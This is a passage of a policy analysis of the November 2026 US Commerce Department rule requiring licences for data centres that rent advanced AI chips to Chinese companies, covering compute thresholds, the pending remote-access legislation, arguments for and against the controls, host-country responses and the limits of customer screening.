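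Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 B200 chips and plans to rent 400 of them to Alibaba. If its supplier knows about the plan, the supplier needs a licence to deliver the chips. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so suppliers cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

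If the Malaysian company starts with only local customers and signs Alibaba a year later, it needs a licence then. BIS treats the change as a new end use, which makes it an in-country transfer. The licence requirement applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. BIS also does not apply its usual *de minimis* exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of US content, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by buying foreign-made servers that contain the chips.

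BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The agency has not committed to approving or refusing most of them.

The rule also has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose products or posts for each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run such systems on a very large scale. But the chips that train a recommender system can also train a language model, and an IaaS provider often cannot see what its customers are running. The exception could therefore be hard to rely on or easy to abuse, depending on how BIS expects providers to verify use.

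### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The threshold equals about 760 H100s. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The threshold is therefore about 330 B200s (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000), or 42 standard eight-chip servers. Epoch AI rates the B200 slightly higher, at 2.5 H100s, which would make the threshold about 300 B200s.

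INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia total about 83 million TPP if they are as powerful as B200s, almost seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. Every large rental with a reported chip count would therefore need a licence if it began today, unless the recommender exception applied.

Smaller rentals can continue and are still useful. A training run like the final one for DeepSeek's V3 model would take about five months on 757 H100s, a cluster just within the limit. That is slow for a company competing at the frontier, but such a cluster would be adequate for fine-tuning and many experiments.

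A company might try to stay within the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of ten places. The rule therefore adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten unconnected sites would apparently not count together. A customer could not easily use them for a single large training run, but could use them to run ten smaller jobs or to serve models to users.

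The requirement seems to cover all advanced chips going into a data centre above the threshold, including those for other customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese companies from the rest. It also calls the threshold and how sites are added up key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

### Rentals that began before the rule

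Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS could, for example, make it difficult for them to buy more chips.

The choice of penalty may reflect a limit on BIS's authority. If the chips arrived years ago and the customer has not changed, there is no new export, reexport or transfer that BIS could require a licence for. BIS can still put pressure on most operators because they will want newer chips, but it would have less leverage over an operator that does not need any.

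Morrison Foerster points out that some of the rule's assertions about these older rentals are contestable, so operators cannot be sure whether they only have to comply from now on or could also face penalties for past rentals. BIS gives them a good argument against such penalties, because its summary describes the restrictions as "new" and as an extension of existing controls. The existing control it mentions is the licence requirement for supplying chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, which did not stop an unrelated data centre from renting to them. Wiley finds that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position on remote access but does not entirely reverse it.

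### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because of the risk that someone would divert the chips, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. The first four are the South-East Asian countries where Chinese firms are known to rent chips.

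Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this licence, provided the required reports are made, but they are not exempt from the remote access requirement. Oracle, for example, could send chips to its data centre in Johor without the country licence. If it knew that the data centre would provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP, it would still need the remote access licence, unless ByteDance used the chips for recommender systems.

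A Japanese operator, by contrast, generally does not need the country licence, but it needs a licence to supply a data centre that serves Tencent above the threshold. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

### What RASA would still add

Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Supplying a data centre in Texas is none of these, even if the chips come from Taiwan. The Texas operator could also take on a Chinese customer later without a licence under the rule, because an in-country transfer must occur in a foreign country.

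A Chinese company that loses its computing power in Malaysia could therefore try to rent the same kind of chips in Texas, though fear of US surveillance might make it hesitate. Either version of RASA would allow BIS to close this gap, because neither requires the chips to be abroad. Under the Senate version, however, BIS would first have to find that the use of the chips had demonstrated a serious risk. It did not have to do this for foreign data centres, so if Congress enacts that version unchanged, BIS could find it easier to restrict Chinese customers in Malaysia than in Texas.

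RASA would also let BIS regulate an existing rental directly, even if the operator never needs to buy another chip. And it would give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis. When McCormick introduced his bill, he said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign adversaries used advanced chips remotely to train AI models. The November 2026 rule shows that BIS could do more with its existing powers than he suggested, at least abroad. But a company contesting the rule could cite his statement and BIS's own letters since 2009.

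### The first weeks

In early December 2026, the rule had been in force for less than three weeks, so most claims about its effects on renting were still forecasts, such as Moonshot's expectation that its model releases would slow down. One of the earliest visible changes came on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits, according to Faisal. The new rule may not have been the only reason for the announcement, which came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about export controls.

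Tracking software can help show whether a chip is still in the data centre that bought it. To apply the new rule, BIS also needs to know who is using the chip, and for that it depends largely on data centre operators' checks on their customers.

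## Who wants remote access restricted and customers screened, and who objects?

Politicians of both US parties want to control remote access. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Chris Coons have joined fellow senators McCormick and Wyden in backing the Senate version of RASA, according to a Crowell & Moring briefing in Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. China's government opposes the restrictions, Nvidia argues for broad access to American computing power, and some policy analysts doubt that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The countries that host the data centres have mostly promised to cooperate while asking what the new rule requires of them.

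### The case for control

The simplest argument for restricting remote access is that if the United States will not let Chinese companies buy its most advanced chips, it makes little sense to let them use the same chips over a network. Lawler, the House bill's sponsor, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls, according to Tan. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that he told Congress the rentals give China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), used similar reasoning when he welcomed the November 2026 rule. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

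The Trump administration has been willing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is older than its Blackwell chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises this policy for helping China develop better frontier models, and calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy chips. As long as H200 sales remain possible, consistency is a reason to treat renting an H200 much like buying one, and to be stricter only about more advanced chips.

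Supporters also worry about military use. Tan notes that the Pentagon uses the same chips in automated targeting projects. An autonomous weapon cannot depend on a data centre in Malaysia, but a developer could train a model there and run it on other hardware in China. However, the best-documented rentals are civilian. INF Tech was training systems for finance and science, and the largest known customers are commercial internet companies. The military argument therefore depends mainly on what China's armed forces could later do with models that such companies train. BIS aimed the November 2026 rule at training in general, writing that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

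IAPS, the think tank that wants managed platforms added to the Senate bill, argues that Congress should settle whether BIS has authority over cloud computing. It would limit the law to items on the Commerce Control List, because a broader text could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software services. The list covers more than AI chips, so the law could still affect remote use of chip-design software. IAPS is open to including finished software such as chatbots if Congress spells out what BIS may control. It thinks this could reduce the government's reliance on powers that were not designed for AI models.

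### The case for letting Chinese firms rent

A rented chip stays outside China, so the provider can cut the customer off if relations worsen. The United States cannot easily recover a chip that a Chinese company has bought. Tan suggests that successive administrations may have not restricted renting partly to keep this leverage.

But a provider cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. The threat of losing access works better against a company that needs the chips every day to run a service than against one that needs them for a few months of training, and training is where rented chips help Chinese firms most.

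Renting may also help US intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, which could reveal what Chinese developers are working on. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question. It is probably greater when a US company runs the data centre than when the operator is a company like Megaspeed in Singapore. The argument therefore offers little reason to protect most of the South-East Asian rentals, but more reason for caution about using RASA to close data centres in the United States to Chinese customers.

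Nvidia contends that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to US technology. Supporters of controls reply that such access gives Chinese competitors time to catch up. If those companies can use US chips to match US models sooner, and perhaps at lower cost, they could take a large share of the world market.

Nvidia benefits when more developers use its chips, whoever they are, but US model developers may lose customers to Chinese companies that use those chips. The case for tying Chinese developers to US technology has also weakened because Beijing has been requiring its technology companies to adopt more domestic chips. The administration still wants developers in other countries to use US technology. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it said the United States was still committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial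 purposes".

Tan mentions pushback against RASA from industry groups without naming any. In *AI Export Controls*, Angela Luna, an analyst at the think tank American Action Forum, accepts that the bill would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military equipment and AI, but warns that it would probably also limit AI innovation in the United States. How much it limited innovation would depend heavily on which version became law, since the House text covers far more customers.

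### Leverage and retaliation

Tan describes cloud controls as a lever that Washington "can pull only once". On this view, Washington should save them until Chinese AI becomes more threatening, because using them early encourages China to make its own chips and leaves the United States with less leverage later.

Tan also presents the opposite argument. As long as Chinese companies can rent the best chips, they have less reason to want the slightly weaker ones that Washington might agree to sell them. Blocking rentals would give Washington more leverage when it offers those sales, and the authority in RASA could serve as a threat even if BIS never used it.

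The second argument seems stronger for a licence requirement than for a ban. BIS can use licences as leverage repeatedly, approving more rentals when relations improve and fewer when they deteriorate. It cannot easily reverse a Chinese company's decision to redesign its systems for domestic chips. But Beijing was already pressing for that, and a company that expects Washington to eventually cut off rentals has a reason to prepare anyway.

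Retaliation is a more immediate risk. In 2025 the United States extended export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies that it had already restricted. China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, partly in response to this and partly because of US tariffs. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, by Tan's figures, and the US defence industry depends on them.

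The truce was already strained before the new rule. On 6 November 2026, US officials told Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that Beijing must immediately deliver the rare earths it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). President Trump later suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. "I understand both sides of it," he said, according to ABC News.

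BIS released the rule on 16 November, and China objected the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for applying US law abroad. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. It promised countermeasures if the United States insists on "going its own way" but also called for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

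Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure in those statements. Trump and Xi Jinping still showed goodwill at that week's Asia-Pacific summit, though analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the chip restrictions could test the truce. China retaliated effectively in 2025, but against broader measures that came with heavy tariffs, so those events do not show that it would retaliate over limits on renting chips.

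### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Host countries have a lot of money at stake. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) puts data centre and cloud investment at 123.5 billion ringgit for the first nine months of 2026 and warns that the rule endangers projects that depend on Chinese demand.

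Before the rule, banks had already halted about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres, Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The banks were reacting to a smuggling investigation and the prospect of new controls, so the figure does not measure the cost of restricting remote access.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply. He said the rule would give investors "clear direction", but that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and what they meant for services to third parties. The government planned to pass the answers on to all 117 approved data centre projects. On smuggling, which is a separate issue from renting access to chips, Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips in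 breach of US rules.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he had concerns about the restrictions. He accepted a separate condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia may export them only to the United States, which is the rule in the headline of The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Neither position settles whether a Malaysian data centre may rent Nvidia chips to Alibaba.

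Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against companies that use Singapore to circumvent them. Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Wong also offered to help US officials check how companies use their chips. In 2025 statistics, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Wong therefore thought the country could manage the rule's effect on trade passing through it, and was more concerned about access for local users. On 17 November, Singapore and the US agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology.

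This response is milder than Tan expected in May, when he predicted diplomatic objections to lost revenue and to US authority over infrastructure in other countries. Dependence on American chips and investment probably explains much of the mildness.

Tan warns that the cost of checking customers might lead foreign data centres to choose Chinese chips over US ones, and that US technical standards could lose influence along with US hardware. He expects the South-East Asian market for data centre space to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. But for now, Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export. An operator that wants to avoid US rules may have to accept fewer and less efficient chips, so a large shift seems unlikely until Chinese production grows.

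### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

Restrictions on Chinese customers work only if providers know which customers are Chinese. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for American providers of infrastructure as a service, mainly to stop foreign hackers from using US servers. The proposal would have required providers to:

- collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, payment information and IP addresses, which identify internet connections
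- verify the customer's identity and that of the people who ultimately own it
- make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same
- report to the department when a foreign customer's work could produce a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks.

The department could also have restricted the accounts of particular foreign customers, or of customers in particular countries, over malicious cyber activity. Without such a restriction, a Chinese company that identified itself could have continued to rent. The proposal would not have covered Megaspeed's rentals from its own data centres, because Megaspeed is not an American provider and does not act as a reseller for one in that business.

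The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final rule. President Trump then revoked the executive order that called for the reports on AI training. He did not revoke the order he had signed in January 2021, which called for the identity checks.

As a possible compromise, the government could require providers to report rentals to Chinese firms without requiring licences for them. This would cost providers less than licensing and help the government estimate how much computing power Chinese firms rent. But it would not stop any rentals, so it would satisfy few of those who consider the access itself dangerous.

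### What a provider can find out

A provider can learn quite a lot about a customer without looking at its data or programs.

| Information | What it can reveal | What it can leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Who signed the contract and who pays | Whether that company is acting for another |
| Ownership records | Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | Who owns a company registered somewhere with secret ownership records |
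| Number of chips and hours | Whether the customer could train a large model | How much it rents from other providers |
| Type of chip | Whether the customer is using chips that the US controls | What it is using them for |

The type and number of chips a customer uses, whether they are connected, and when and for how long it uses them are more informative together than separately. A customer that reserves thousands of connected Blackwell chips for three months could well be training a large model, while one that uses a few dozen chips, mostly during the day, is more likely to be running a service.

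The November 2026 rule relies mainly on ownership and volume, so an operator can apply it to most customers without inspecting their work. Only the exception for recommender systems depends on what the customer is doing.

Tan suggests restricting only chips more powerful than those needed for common services such as video streaming and storage, which could spare many ordinary customers from checks. He would begin with strict identity checks on BIS-blacklisted companies and their affiliates, and would audit customers whose use exceeds a threshold. BIS could then focus its licensing reviews on clusters large enough to train frontier models. This would reduce the burden considerably, but a company could still avoid attention by hiding its connection to a blacklisted one.

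### Why screening can fail

Tan identifies several obstacles: shell companies can conceal a customer's real owner, virtual private networks can disguise its location, and a customer can divide its work among several data centres. Alibaba used a shell company to deal with Megaspeed, which shows that the name on a contract may reveal little about the customer. Firms also use shell companies for tax and other lawful reasons, so a provider cannot treat every offshore owner as a sign of deception.

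Even a careful provider can't see a customer's total use if the customer rents a moderate amount of computing power from each of five unrelated companies. A government that received reports from all five could add them up if the customer used recognisable names. Distant clusters are poorly suited to a single large training run, so screening is more likely to miss many small jobs than one very large one.

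Inspecting what customers run would answer some of these questions. Cloud providers generally say they do not do this, partly to protect privacy, although Tan writes that they have the technical ability. An inspector might see personal data, a company's source code, or a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Many cloud companies also develop their own AI models, so customers would have to trust a competitor with their trade secrets. Because a disguised customer looks like an ordinary one, providers would also have to inspect many companies that have nothing to do with China.

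### Who would check the checks?

Private companies do most of the work, since the November 2026 rule, as quoted by Johnson, requires "robust due diligence" from them. Johari, by contrast, spoke of more extensive customer checks "by US authorities", according to Malaysia's state news agency. Either way, BIS has to check whether operators are doing their job. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already stretched thin enforcing controls on hardware.

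The Megaspeed case shows how long an investigation can take. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected the company with help from Singapore's authorities. Yet the Malaysian subsidiary ordered GB300 chips a month later, according to records that Reuters reviewed. In November 2026 the Justice Department's criminal investigation was still open. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

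That investigation covered one company in a country that cooperated, and it was mainly about where the chips went. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but to find out who used them over the previous year, BIS would need reliable customer records, which it would have to get from the operator it is investigating.
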